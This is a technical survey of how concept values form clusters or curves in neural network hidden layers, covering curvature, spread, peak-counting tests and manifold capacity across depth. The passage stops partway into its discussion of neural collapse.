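# Clusters and curves: the shapes of concept values in neural network layers, and how they change with depth

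## Concept values, hidden layers and two kinds of shape

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It works in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer computes for one input is called an activation. Its numbers can be used as coordinates, so each activation is a point in space, and researchers can study which points lie close together and what shape a group of them makes.

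They ask because the shapes may show how a network represents concepts. Changing one thing about the input, such as the day of the week a sentence mentions, moves the point. The points for Monday might form one compact cloud and those for Tuesday another, with nothing in between. Or the points might lie along a curve that passes gradually from Monday to Tuesday. There is evidence for both shapes and for mixtures, and the shape can differ between early and late layers.

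### Activations and hidden space

Two numbers locate a point on a page, and three locate a point in a room. In a network, an activation is a point located by hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but distances and angles in it follow the same formulas. Hidden space is the space of all possible activations at a given layer between input and output. Depth is a layer's distance from the input, often given as a fraction of all layers, so layer 28 of 32 is at a depth of 87.5%.

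*The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), an introduction to the subject by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives an example from an image network. The network is given a picture of a car in a valley and an instruction to accelerate left or right, and has to predict the next picture. Its first part, the encoder, turns the picture into an activation. Goodfire plotted the activations for pictures with the car in different places. The points formed something like a piece of string, with neighbouring points coming from pictures where the car was in neighbouring positions.

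Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of 4,096 numbers for every token at each of its 32 layers. One sentence therefore yields many activations. Each layer adds its result to the list it received, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, worked with sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They altered the activation at the word "Monday" at layer 2 and measured the effect at the closing full stop at layer 28. These two activations are in different hidden spaces, so anyone describing the shape of weekdays has to specify which space they mean.

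### Concepts as sets of values

In this literature, a concept is a set of possible values. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) treats a concept as a space with some real-world meaning, with time as a line, place as a plane or a sphere, and the simplest concepts as just two values, present and absent. Many accounts add a distance between values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of days between two weekdays, so Tuesday is closer to Monday than Thursday is.

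Some concepts are binary, such as whether a robot's gripper is open. Ages and letters of the alphabet have an order, days and months have a cyclical order, and temperature and distance vary continuously. Animals have no natural order. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, leaves curve-fitting on unordered concepts such as animals to future work because extending the method to them is not straightforward.

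Values can be ordered without being continuous. Days of the week are ordered, but the calendar has no day between Monday and Tuesday, whereas there are infinitely many distances between 12 cm and 13 cm. A point between Monday and Tuesday could still mean something, such as late Monday evening or doubt about which of the two days the speaker means. Experiments can test whether a language model uses the space between its representations of Monday and Tuesday in this way.

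### Realized geometry

To speak of the shape of a concept, one has to say which points count. A workable definition comes from *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Suppose that a handful of concepts describes the scene: where the target is, whether the gripper is open, how far the wrist has turned. Pick one and hold all the others fixed. For each value of the chosen concept, take the mean activation. The realized geometry is the set of these means, together with the rule that assigns a mean to each value. In symbols,

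φ(v; c) = E[ a | z = v, all other concepts = c ]

where a is the activation, z is the concept that varies, v is one of its values, c is the fixed setting of everything else and E is the average.

The gripper state has two values and gives two points. The distance to the target varies continuously and gives a curve. Although angles wrap around, the wrist angle gives an arc instead of a circle because the joint stops short of a full turn, which keeps the ends of the arc far apart.

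The same paper distinguishes this shape from whether a concept is readable. A linear probe, which is a linear function trained to recover a concept value from activations, can succeed whatever the shape. For example, if the value t produces the activation (t, cos t, sin t), a probe that uses only the first number recovers t perfectly, even though the points lie on a helix. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not how they are arranged.

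Holding everything else fixed is feasible in a robot simulator but nearly impossible in ordinary text. Researchers who study language models therefore often average the activations from many inputs that share a value, and call the result a centroid. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer. The centroids for weekdays and months lay in order around a loop, and those for letters and ages lay in order along an open curve. A centroid gives the centre of a set of activations, but not how widely they scatter or whether they form one group or two.

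### Blobs, paths and the space between values

A blob is a compact cloud of activations that has a single density peak and belongs to one concept value or class. A path is a continuous curve in hidden space along which a concept's value changes gradually.

Clouds arise because inputs that share one value differ in other ways. In *Neural population geometry*, a review that covers both brains and artificial networks, Chung and Abbott (2021) describe how photographs of dogs vary in viewing angle, size and breed. Each photograph maps to a different point, and together the points form a dog cloud, separate from the cat cloud. The same is true of words. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) took 40 words, sampled 100 Wikipedia passages for each, and treated each word's 100 activations as a cloud.

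In the purest form of the blob picture, the values have no order. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared candidate shapes by the distances each predicts between values. Their cluster hypothesis sets the distance at 0 for two activations with the same value and at 1 for any two with different values, so 1 January is as far from 2 January as from 1 July. On a line, distance grows with the difference between the values. On a circle, 31 December is next to 1 January. They found examples of all three shapes among expressions of time.

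Real activations can form clusters and a curve at once, as those for the weekdays do. Gupta and colleagues took short excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and projected the activations onto the plane of the weekday ring. The activations for each day lay at a typical (root-mean-square) distance of 0.65 ring radii from their centre, and the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the days overlapped. The researchers then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average for that context to remove its effect. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven distinct clusters appeared in calendar order round the ring.

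The centroids alone are not enough to determine what lies between them. A smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so finding one is no evidence for a path. The order of the points is better evidence of structure. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest of the 360 possible round trips through the seven centroids visits the days in calendar order, though this result still describes only the centroids.

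Concept values form a path rather than a row of blobs if the stretches between neighbouring values meet two conditions. Ordinary inputs should sometimes produce activations there, and those activations should affect the network's output as intermediate values would. Gupta and colleagues call the belief that every point on a fitted curve corresponds to a meaningful value the *continuous manifold assumption*. The first condition is easy to meet for the car in the valley, since the car can stop anywhere and each position has its own picture. For a ring through seven weekday centroids, we initially have no such reason to expect activations between the centroids.

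The activations for one concept do not always form a single blob. *Capsule Lens* (2026) examines the concept "stripes" at layer 12 of CLIP ViT-B/32, a network that relates images to text. The activations fall into two separate groups by direction, although their lengths vary smoothly.

The shape also depends on which concept is varied. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) begins with a single object and varies its orientation or location continuously, which spreads the object's one point into a set of points. On that account, the cloud of points for dogs contains many paths along which pose or position changes while the animal remains a dog. Varying the category therefore produces clusters, while varying the pose may trace a curve through one of them.

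### What the papers call these shapes

"Blob" and "path" are descriptive labels, and most papers use other words. "Cluster" is common for compact groups. "Manifold" can mean almost any of the shapes above, though in mathematics it is a set of points that looks flat up close, such as a curve or a sheet. Chung and Abbott's "point-cloud manifold" is a cloud that presumably has such a surface underneath, obscured by noise and sparse sampling. They grant that real neural data are often not manifolds in the strict sense. *Beyond Scalars* (2024), a study of image networks, defines a concept as a manifold and represents it with a cloud of activations. Tiblias and colleagues count clusters among their "feature manifolds".

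"Representation manifold" is a narrower term, which Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treated formally in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. In Modell's later paper, it is the set of points produced by a continuous map that sends each concept value to its own place in the space. An interval of values gives a curve, a circle gives a loop and a rectangle gives a sheet. The shape therefore depends on what structure one assumes the values have. The days of the week give a loop if they are treated as a circle, but seven points if they are treated as separate items. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) concede in a footnote to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". A claim that manifolds shrink with depth may therefore concern clouds, curves or both.

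In *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues use "path" in a second sense, for the route from input to output, with one step for each layer. That route crosses layers, whereas a path of concept values lies within a single layer.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that many real-world data sets with many variables lie on or near sets of far fewer dimensions. If the hypothesis is right, a few coordinates can describe data that seem to need thousands. Clusters and curves are both compatible with it, since a set of few dimensions can be one connected piece or several separate ones.

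### Where the accounts disagree

According to the influential linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept, and each weight gives the strength of its concept. A value that changes gradually then moves the activation along a straight line, without forming clusters or curves.

Bhalla and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues consider this too simple, because they hold that many concepts lie on curves and that the curves influence what the network does. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, moving an activation along the fitted curve changed the model's answers through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line between two days made the answers jump. Gupta and colleagues accept the circular layout but regard the weekdays as seven discrete states. They leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to future work, so their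 result alone is not evidence against a curve for distance or temperature. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) are more conciliatory. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how a language model counts the characters in a line of text, they suggest that discrete features and a continuous manifold can sometimes be equivalent descriptions of the same thing.

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether a network ever uses the region between neighbouring values. They also disagree about how much of a shape comes from the analysis. For example, if half the activations for an ambiguous sentence fall in the Monday cloud and half in the Tuesday cloud, their mean lies between the two, where there may be no activations at all. Depth complicates both disputes, because the answers may differ from layer to layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily round the weekday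 ring at layer 2, the output changed in steps, but moving one at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly. Depth also raises the questions of whether curves straighten or bend between input and output, and whether clouds tighten, merge or split.

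## How curvature, spread and the number of peaks are measured

Papers on hidden space use "curvature" for four different things, and a network can have a lot of one and little of another. Spread and the number of peaks depend on which activations are included in the calculation.

### Four kinds of curvature

The curvature of a concept curve measures how sharply the activations in one layer turn as the concept's value changes, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. The curvature of a dataset's surface measures how far the surface through all inputs' activations in one layer departs from a flat sheet, and it doesn't use concept values. The curvature of a sentence is calculated from the activations of successive words in one layer, and the curvature of a token's route is calculated from the activations of one token in successive layers.

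Suppose a layer adds the same vector to the activations of all seven weekdays. The weekday ring moves but keeps its shape, so the curvature of the concept curve doesn't change. If the next layer adds another vector in the same direction, each weekday's path through the layers is straight. If it instead adds a vector in the opposite direction, each path doubles back, but the ring still keeps its shape.

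*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) computes curvature across words and curvature across layers separately for every word in a set of stories fed to the language model Qwen3-4B. At the last word of a sentence, the curvature across words depends partly on the first word of the next sentence, but the curvature across layers does not. The paper standardises the activations within each story only when computing curvature across words, so the two sets of values are not on the same scale.

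### Turning angles, circles and path lengths

Concept curves, sentences and routes through layers are all sequences of points, so the same formulas apply to them. Call the points x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ be the step from one point to the next. The turning angle between two successive steps is

θₖ = arccos( vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (|vₖ| |vₖ₊₁|) )

The turning angle θ is 0 degrees if the sequence continues straight and 180 degrees if it reverses. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) average this angle over a sequence of tokens. They subtract a layer's average from the first layer's and call the difference "straightening". Another group, He and colleagues, uses 1 − cos θ instead, which ranges from 0 for a straight line to 2 for a reversal.

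Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measure the turning angle along routes through the layers. For prompts of several tokens, they first average the activations of all the tokens, so the route describes the whole prompt, and the routes of individual tokens may turn quite differently. Their routes begin at the input embedding, before any layer has acted, while He and colleagues start at the output of the first layer. The two procedures could give different curvatures for the same word in the same model.

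*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a curvature measure for concept curves that is tied to physical distance. The researchers moved a simulated robot hand along straight lines, recorded up to 24 points per line, and projected the activations onto the three dimensions that best encode the hand's position. They took the median angle between successive segments of about 7 cm and compared it with the angle in random three-dimensional projections of the same activations.

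A baseline of this kind matters because even points scattered at random in a space of many dimensions have a typical turning angle of about 120 degrees. Successive steps share a point, which is added in one step and subtracted in the next, so each step tends to be followed by a partial step back. Noise in the centroids of a concept curve increases the turning angle for the same reason. Hosseini and colleagues therefore compare ordinary text with the same tokens in shuffled order.

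Menger curvature takes distance into account as well as angle. Any three points that are not in a line lie on exactly one circle, and the Menger curvature is 1 divided by the circle's radius R:

c = 1/R = 4A / ( |x₁ − x₂| |x₂ − x₃| |x₁ − x₃| )

where A is the area of the triangle that the points form. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), which studies the activations of language models as they reason, applies this definition to the distances as they are. Hosseini and colleagues first rescale every step to length 1. Their value then depends only on the turning angle and equals 2 sin(θ/2), so it adds little to the angle itself.

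A third measure compares the length of a path with the straight-line distance between its ends:

ratio = ( |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ₋₁| ) / |xₙ − x₁|

The ratio is 1 for a straight path and larger for any other. He and colleagues compute it for routes through the layers. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) applies the same kind of ratio to how a representation changes during training. Straight steps between sampled points cut across bends in the path, so the measured length depends on the number of points sampled, and the paper repeats every test of path length with fewer points.

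One can also fit a smooth curve to a concept's activations and measure distances along it. Wurgaft and colleagues did this for the image network that follows a car in a valley, comparing all 1,225 pairs of 50 car positions. Distances along the activation curve correlated almost perfectly (0.996) with distances along the corresponding curve of the network's outputs. Straight-line distances between the activations hardly correlated with them (0.06), because the curve loops round and a straight line cuts across the loop.

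### Seven points on a circle

An idealised weekday ring, with seven points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, shows how the measures differ. Neighbours are 2 sin(180°/7) = 0.868 apart, and the turning angle at each point is 360°/7 = 51.4 degrees. Any three of the points lie on the same circle of radius 1, so the Menger curvature is 1. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, so the arc between them is 2.69 long and the chord is 1.95, a ratio of 1.38. If the path is measured as three straight steps instead of an arc, its length is 2.60 and the ratio is 1.34.

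The table gives the results for the same ring, for one twice as large, and for one with twice as many points.

| Measure | 7 points, radius 1 | 7 points, radius 2 | 14 points, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning angle | 51.4° | 51.4° | 25.7° |
| Menger curvature | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Menger curvature with steps rescaled to 1 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.445 |
| Path in straight steps ÷ chord, over three sevenths of the circle | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.37 |

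If a layer doubles every activation, Menger curvature halves although the shape has not changed. Turning angles do not change with scale, but they depend on the number of values. If the twelve months lay on the same circle as the seven weekdays, the path through them would turn by 30 degrees at each point instead of 51.4. Turning angles are therefore safer for comparing one concept across layers, and Menger curvature for comparing concepts within a layer.

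### The surface of a whole dataset

A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, so a single angle cannot describe it. Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, start from the flat sheet that best fits the activations around a point. The sheet has d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, which leaves D − d directions at right angles to it. For each of these directions they estimate how the surface rises or falls away from the sheet, and collect the second derivatives in a matrix called the Hessian. Its d eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, written κ. The mean absolute principal curvature is their average size over all the directions:

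MAPC = ( sum of all |κ| ) / ( d (D − d) )

On an ordinary sphere of radius r, both principal curvatures are 1/r, and so is their mean. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube of radius r bends in only one direction, so its principal curvatures are 1/r and 0, and their mean is 1/(2r).

The calculation needs many points close together, but photographs in a dataset are far apart. Kaufman and Azencot therefore made 1,024 near-copies of each picture by removing different combinations of its ten weakest components, and passed them all through the network. They checked their code on spheres and ellipsoids, whose curvature is known exactly. On the ellipsoid, the error fell quickly towards zero as they added points, though these two-dimensional surfaces are an easier case than photographs. Because the method uses near-copies, it measures how the network bends a tiny patch around one picture, not what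 lies between two different pictures or two values of a concept.

The mean absolute principal curvature also depends on the number of dimensions, because it averages over all the perpendicular directions. A circle of radius 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions has a Menger curvature of 1, but it bends only towards its centre. If one of the 4,095 perpendicular directions points there, the others contribute nothing and the mean is 1/4,095. Differences in this measure between layers of different widths may therefore partly reflect the number of dimensions.

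### Spread and dimension

The simplest measure of spread is the root-mean-square radius, the typical distance of activations from their mean:

r = √( average of |a − μ|² )

For the spread of one value, μ is the centroid of that value, and for the spread of a layer it is the mean of all activations. Small deviations add up in a space of many dimensions, since a cloud with standard deviation σ along each of D axes has a radius of σ√D. With σ = 0.1 and 4,096 dimensions, the radius is 6.4, compared with 1 for the seven points. Two such clouds with centres 0.868 apart would still barely overlap, because each has a standard deviation of only 0.1 along the line that joins them. Manifold capacity and the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter also take into account the positions of other clouds.

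The participation ratio describes how evenly the spread is shared among directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes of a set of activations, then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio is exactly m when the variance is equal along m axes and zero along the rest, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.22. The seven points on the circle vary equally along two axes, so their participation ratio is 2. The circle's intrinsic dimension is only 1, because one number is enough to locate a point on it.

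*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced a way to estimate this dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours. Divide the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest, and call the result m. If the points are spread evenly at that scale over a set of d dimensions, the probability that m is at most t is 1 − t⁻ᵈ, a formula that *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives. The median of m is then 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions, where there is so much room just beyond the nearest neighbour that the next one is hardly any further away. The value of d that best fits N points is

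d = N / ( ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m_N )

The estimate requires a large random sample. It fails on the seven points because each has two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance. Every m is therefore 1, every logarithm is 0, and the estimated dimension is infinite.

Noise can raise the estimated dimension of a curve. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, scattered 20,000 points around a spiral drawn on a plane. The estimated dimension was 2 when neighbouring points were closer together than the size of the noise, and fell to 1 only when they were more than about ten times that distance apart. Doimo's remedy, comparing more distant neighbours, made the curve detectable at a somewhat smaller scale. A noisy path in hidden space can likewise look like a blob at close range, so an intrinsic dimension means little without the scale at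 which it was measured.

### Which peaks to count

Researchers can count peaks in the cloud of a single value, such as all activations for Monday, in the pooled values of one concept, such as the activations for every weekday, or in the whole dataset. If the weekdays form seven blobs, Monday's cloud has one peak and the pooled distribution has seven. In a dataset that covers every subject, all seven blobs might sit inside one broad peak, so a single peak there does not rule out separate clusters for the values of a concept. Doimo counts peaks across a whole dataset, a large collection of photographs, where one peak can hold a whole group of related classes.

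The cloud of a single value can also have more than one peak. *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (2023) compared three tests on the pixels of handwritten digits. All three found more than one peak among the images of the digit 1, but their results differed for 5, 6 and 9.

Peaks also reflect how often each value occurs. A robot that pauses 5 cm and 20 cm from its target will produce many activations for those two distances and fewer for the rest. The density would have two peaks even if distance followed a continuous path. Peaks are evidence against such a path only if the region between them is nearly empty even though the inputs include the values in between.

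### Three tests for peaks

Density-peak clustering works directly in many dimensions. In the form that Doimo uses, it estimates the density around each activation from the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbour:

ρ = k / ( N ω rᵈ )

where N is the number of activations, d is the intrinsic dimension and ω is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. A peak is a point with a high density that is far from any denser point. In the original method, the user picks out such points by hand. *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering* (2018) presents a modified version, and *DADApy* (2022), which describes a software package for these methods, explains the criterion. It treats every local maximum as a candidate, and compares the logarithm of its density with that at the saddle, the highest point on the border with a neighbouring peak. The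 candidate counts only if the difference is sufficiently larger than the combined error of the two estimates.

The result still depends on how strict this criterion is and on the intrinsic dimension. In ten dimensions, a neighbour distance that is 10% shorter implies a density 2.9 times as high. With an estimated dimension of 20, the same distances would imply a density 8.2 times as high, and a minor bump could be counted as a peak.

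The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in 1985, works on a single list of numbers. Let F(x) be the share of the numbers that are no larger than x. *Z-Dip* (2025) gives the definition:

dip = the smallest value, over all unimodal distributions G, of max |F(x) − G(x)|

The dip is thus the distance to the closest distribution with one peak. According to *Extension of the Dip-test Repertoire* (2023), it never exceeds 0.25, and a value near 0 indicates a single peak. The test assumes there is one peak and checks whether the data contradict this. If they don't, the reason may only be that the sample was too small.

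Activations have thousands of coordinates, so each must be reduced to a single number before using the dip test. This can create peaks as well as hide them. Points spread evenly around a ring have no clusters, but when projected onto a line they pile up at both ends, and the test would find two peaks. Other projections can make two separate clusters overlap. The multivariate test mentioned above uses many random projections, and measures distances within them, so that the result depends less on any one projection.

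Kurtosis is easier to compute but much less reliable for this purpose. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and researchers usually subtract 3 so that a Gaussian scores 0. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* gives −1.2 for a uniform distribution and −2, the minimum, for two equally likely values. A strongly negative value does not reliably indicate two peaks, nor does a value near 0 reliably indicate one.

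Excess kurtosis does not reliably show whether a distribution has one peak or two. Two equal Gaussian clouds with centres three standard deviations apart have two peaks and a kurtosis of −0.96, while a uniform distribution, which has no dip, has a kurtosis of −1.2, further from 0. The problem is worse when the clouds are unequal in size. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* points out that two groups of very unequal size give a positive kurtosis, and that an 80/20 split gives a value close to 0. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the kurtosis is exactly 0 at a split of about 79 to 21, however far apart the clouds are.

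### When neighbouring clouds merge

Two clouds can have different centres and still form a single peak. Suppose two equal Gaussian clouds have the same standard deviation σ in every direction, with centres at −h and +h on a line. By symmetry, the density along that line has either a peak or the bottom of a valley at the midpoint. Its second derivative there has the same sign as h² − σ², so there is a valley only if h is greater than σ, which means the centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

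In the seven-point example, neighbouring points are 0.868 apart. Two neighbouring clouds on their own would merge into a single peak once the standard deviation along each axis passed 0.434. With all seven clouds in an even ring in a plane, seven faint peaks remain until the deviation reaches 0.707, when a single peak at the centre replaces them. But at 0.434 the peaks are only about 3% denser than the gaps. A density estimated from k neighbours has a relative error of about 1/√k, so detecting that difference would take more than a thousand neighbours within one peak.

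The real weekdays are close to this limit. Gupta and colleagues found centroids 44 to 60 degrees apart around the ring, so the spacing is less regular than in the example. In their web text, neighbouring centroids are 0.90 ring radii apart, so their peaks would merge at a scatter of 0.45 radii per axis. The measured scatter is 0.65 radii, or about 0.46 per axis if it is equal in both directions. With the effect of context removed, the scatter is 0.16 per axis, and neighbouring centroids are more than five standard deviations apart. These comparisons assume Gaussian clouds and apply only to the plane of the ring. Weekdays that overlap there may still be separate in other dimensions.

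## The case that concept values form compact clusters

Many networks end in a linear readout, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the largest sum. The borders between answers are therefore flat, and the network makes a mistake whenever an activation lies on the wrong side of one. Earlier layers can make mistakes rarer by shrinking the cloud of activations for each value or by moving the clouds apart. Either change also widens the gap at the border, so small disturbances are less likely to change the output.

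This argument for compact clusters also applies to ordered values. A language model has to output one token from a fixed list, which contains "Monday" and "Tuesday" but nothing halfway between them. When the right answer is "Tuesday", discarding the differences between sentences with that answer makes the choice more reliable. On this view, we should expect weekday clusters to overlap in a layer that has not finished separating them.

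### Untangling

*Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) describes object recognition in primates as a geometric problem. Each glimpse of a face produces a pattern of activity across the cells that carry signals out of the eye. There are about a million of these cells, so the pattern is a point in a space with about a million dimensions. As the head turns, the point moves over a curved surface. The surfaces for two people's faces never cross, but they are crumpled together like two sheets of paper in one ball. Because the surfaces don't cross, the eye's signals contain enough information to tell the two people apart, but no flat border separates the surfaces. Untangling means transforming the activity in stages until a flat border can separate them.

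DiCarlo and Cox cite recordings from inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway they describe. A linear classifier applied to about 200 neurons there could identify an object's category despite changes in its position and size. The same kind of classifier failed on an equally large simulated population from V1, an early stage. More powerful classifiers did little better on the inferotemporal neurons, so the success came from how the activity was arranged rather than from the choice of classifier.

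Values can be untangled without forming compact clusters. DiCarlo and Cox compared two simulated populations of neurons that both separate two faces. In one, every neuron ignores pose, so all views of a face collapse to a single point. In the other, neurons tolerate only limited changes of view, and each face keeps a flattened surface on which pose still varies smoothly. DiCarlo and Cox prefer the second because other readouts can recover pose, position and size from it. Arguing for compact clusters therefore requires a stronger claim than theirs, that the variation among the points for each value also shrinks.

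### How many clouds a linear readout can separate

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) shows how separability depends on the size and shape of the clouds. It considers P clouds in a space of N dimensions, each labelled +1 or −1 at random. The clouds are separable if a flat border through the origin can put every point of the +1 clouds on one side and every point of the −1 clouds on the other. As P increases with N fixed, the share of labellings for which such a border exists falls from almost all to almost none. When N is large, this drop is sharp, and the value of P/N at which it happens is called the manifold capacity.

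Capacity is highest when each cloud is a single point. The number of labellings of P points that a flat border can produce is

2 × [ C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and no subset of N or fewer points is linearly dependent. Four points in two dimensions allow 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings, exactly half. The share is always half when P = 2N, which makes the capacity of points 2. At the other extreme, each cloud fills a whole flat sheet of D dimensions. The border then has to run parallel to every sheet, which uses up D dimensions per cloud, and capacity drops to 2/(1 + 2D). For D = 20 that is one cloud for every 20.5 dimensions.

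Real clouds fall between these limits. Only the parts of a cloud that constrain the border matter, and Chung and colleagues call a representative point from those parts an anchor point. A cloud's anchor point changes with the positions and labels of the other clouds. The typical distance of the anchor points from the centre gives the cloud's radius R, in units of the centre's distance from the origin. Their spread over directions gives its dimension D. If D is more than about 5, the cloud has nearly the same capacity as a ball with that radius and dimension. Unless the clouds are very small, the number of dimensions needed per cloud is then roughly

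N/P ≈ 1 + D R² / (1 + R²)

A cloud with dimension D = 20 and radius R = 1 needs about 11 dimensions. Halving R reduces that number to 5, and halving D instead reduces it to 6. Chung and Abbott stress that small clouds with many dimensions can be as separable as large clouds with few.

High capacity is little evidence of the shape inside a cloud. The theory covers rings as well as balls, and a ring of activations can be just as separable from its neighbours as a ball. Because capacity is defined using random labels, it also suits categories better than ordered values such as distance. A readout for distance might need to separate values below 10 cm from values above it, but it would rarely need to separate 3, 7 and 12 cm from 4, 8 and 11 cm. A curve can make the first split easy and still have low capacity.

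### Layer by layer in image networks

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), Cohen, Chung and colleagues applied the theory to networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They took 50 classes at a time and treated the activations for each class as a cloud of points. In AlexNet, an early image network, the mean dimension of the clouds fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer. Their mean radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8.

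Putting these values into the approximation above gives about 54 dimensions per class for R = 1.4 and D = 80, and about 9 for R = 0.8 and D = 20. These estimates are rough, partly because they ignore correlations between the centres of the clouds, which also fell with depth, but they show that the fall in dimension matters more than the fall in radius. Reducing only the dimension would leave 14 dimensions per class, while reducing only the radius would leave 32. Cohen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their full method. Balls with the measured dimension, but with the radius fixed at its value for the input pixels, had 90% of the actual capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones.

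Capacity, measured relative to randomly grouped points, rose about tenfold from the pixels to the last layers, and most of the gain came in the later layers. The deeper networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern. The clouds' dimension rose in intermediate layers before it fell, so they did not contract steadily. A cloud with a radius of 0.8 still contains a lot of variation, even though a flat boundary can separate it from the others.

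Cohen and colleagues also made clouds by shifting or shearing single photographs by continuously varying amounts. Capacity for these clouds rose even more, by almost a factor of 100 for the strongest distortions. Here the networks compressed a continuous variable. Position is a nuisance variable when naming objects, though it would be the concept of interest for a network that steers a robot arm.

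Separability also correlates with accuracy. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) compared four versions of ResNet-50, some of them built or trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. Capacity peaked in the layer just before classification, and capacity in that layer predicted accuracy across networks and attack strengths. Attacks widened the class clouds, most quickly in the undefended network and most slowly in the one trained on attacked images. These results fit the argument for compact clouds, which predicts that activations from wider clouds land on the wrong side of a border more often.

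### Words and blanks in language models

A network has to work out the category of a photograph, but a sentence usually contains the word itself. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) shows how much this difference matters in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in blanked-out words, and four other early transformers. Most have 12 layers and compute 768 numbers per token. The researchers grouped activations by word (80 frequent words), part of speech (33 classes), semantic tag (61) and type of named entity, with 50 examples per group.

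When a blank replaced the word, capacity rose through the layers of BERT by a similar proportion for words, parts of speech, semantic tags and entities. The radius, dimension and centre correlations of the clouds fell. When the word was visible, capacity was highest at the input, where each word has its own embedding, and then fell through the layers, most steeply for the words themselves. A compact cloud at a visible word such as "Monday" may therefore be partly left over from the input, while one at a blank is formed by the network's layers.

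Both trends make sense if clouds tighten around whatever the network has to output at that position. At a blank, BERT has to predict a word. At a visible word, the layers add information from the surrounding sentence, which spreads the word's cloud. The exception among visible words also fits this account. When a word can belong to at least three parts of speech, the network has to use the sentence to work out which one applies. The part-of-speech clouds for these words became more separable with depth, most of all in the middle layers.

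More recent transformers also keep structure inside a word's cloud. Hu and colleagues studied 23 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. For about 1,000 words, they compared each word's activation in a neutral prompt with its activations in other prompts, such as ones about the feelings it evokes or a typical situation involving it. The leading direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in these shifts. It would have accounted for most of the variance if context moved every word the same way. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones at a quarter, half and three quarters of the models' depth.

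This 2026 result doesn't test capacity, but it weakens the idea that variation within a cloud is irrelevant. A classifier can discard everything except the label, but a language model may need the way a word is used in one sentence to predict the next several words, so compressing the word to a point could make those predictions worse.

### Neural collapse

The most extreme clustering occurs in image classifiers that continue training after they learn to label every training image correctly. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets. They ran most of them for 350 passes through the data, well past 99.9% training accuracy, and tracked the activations in the last layer before the readout.

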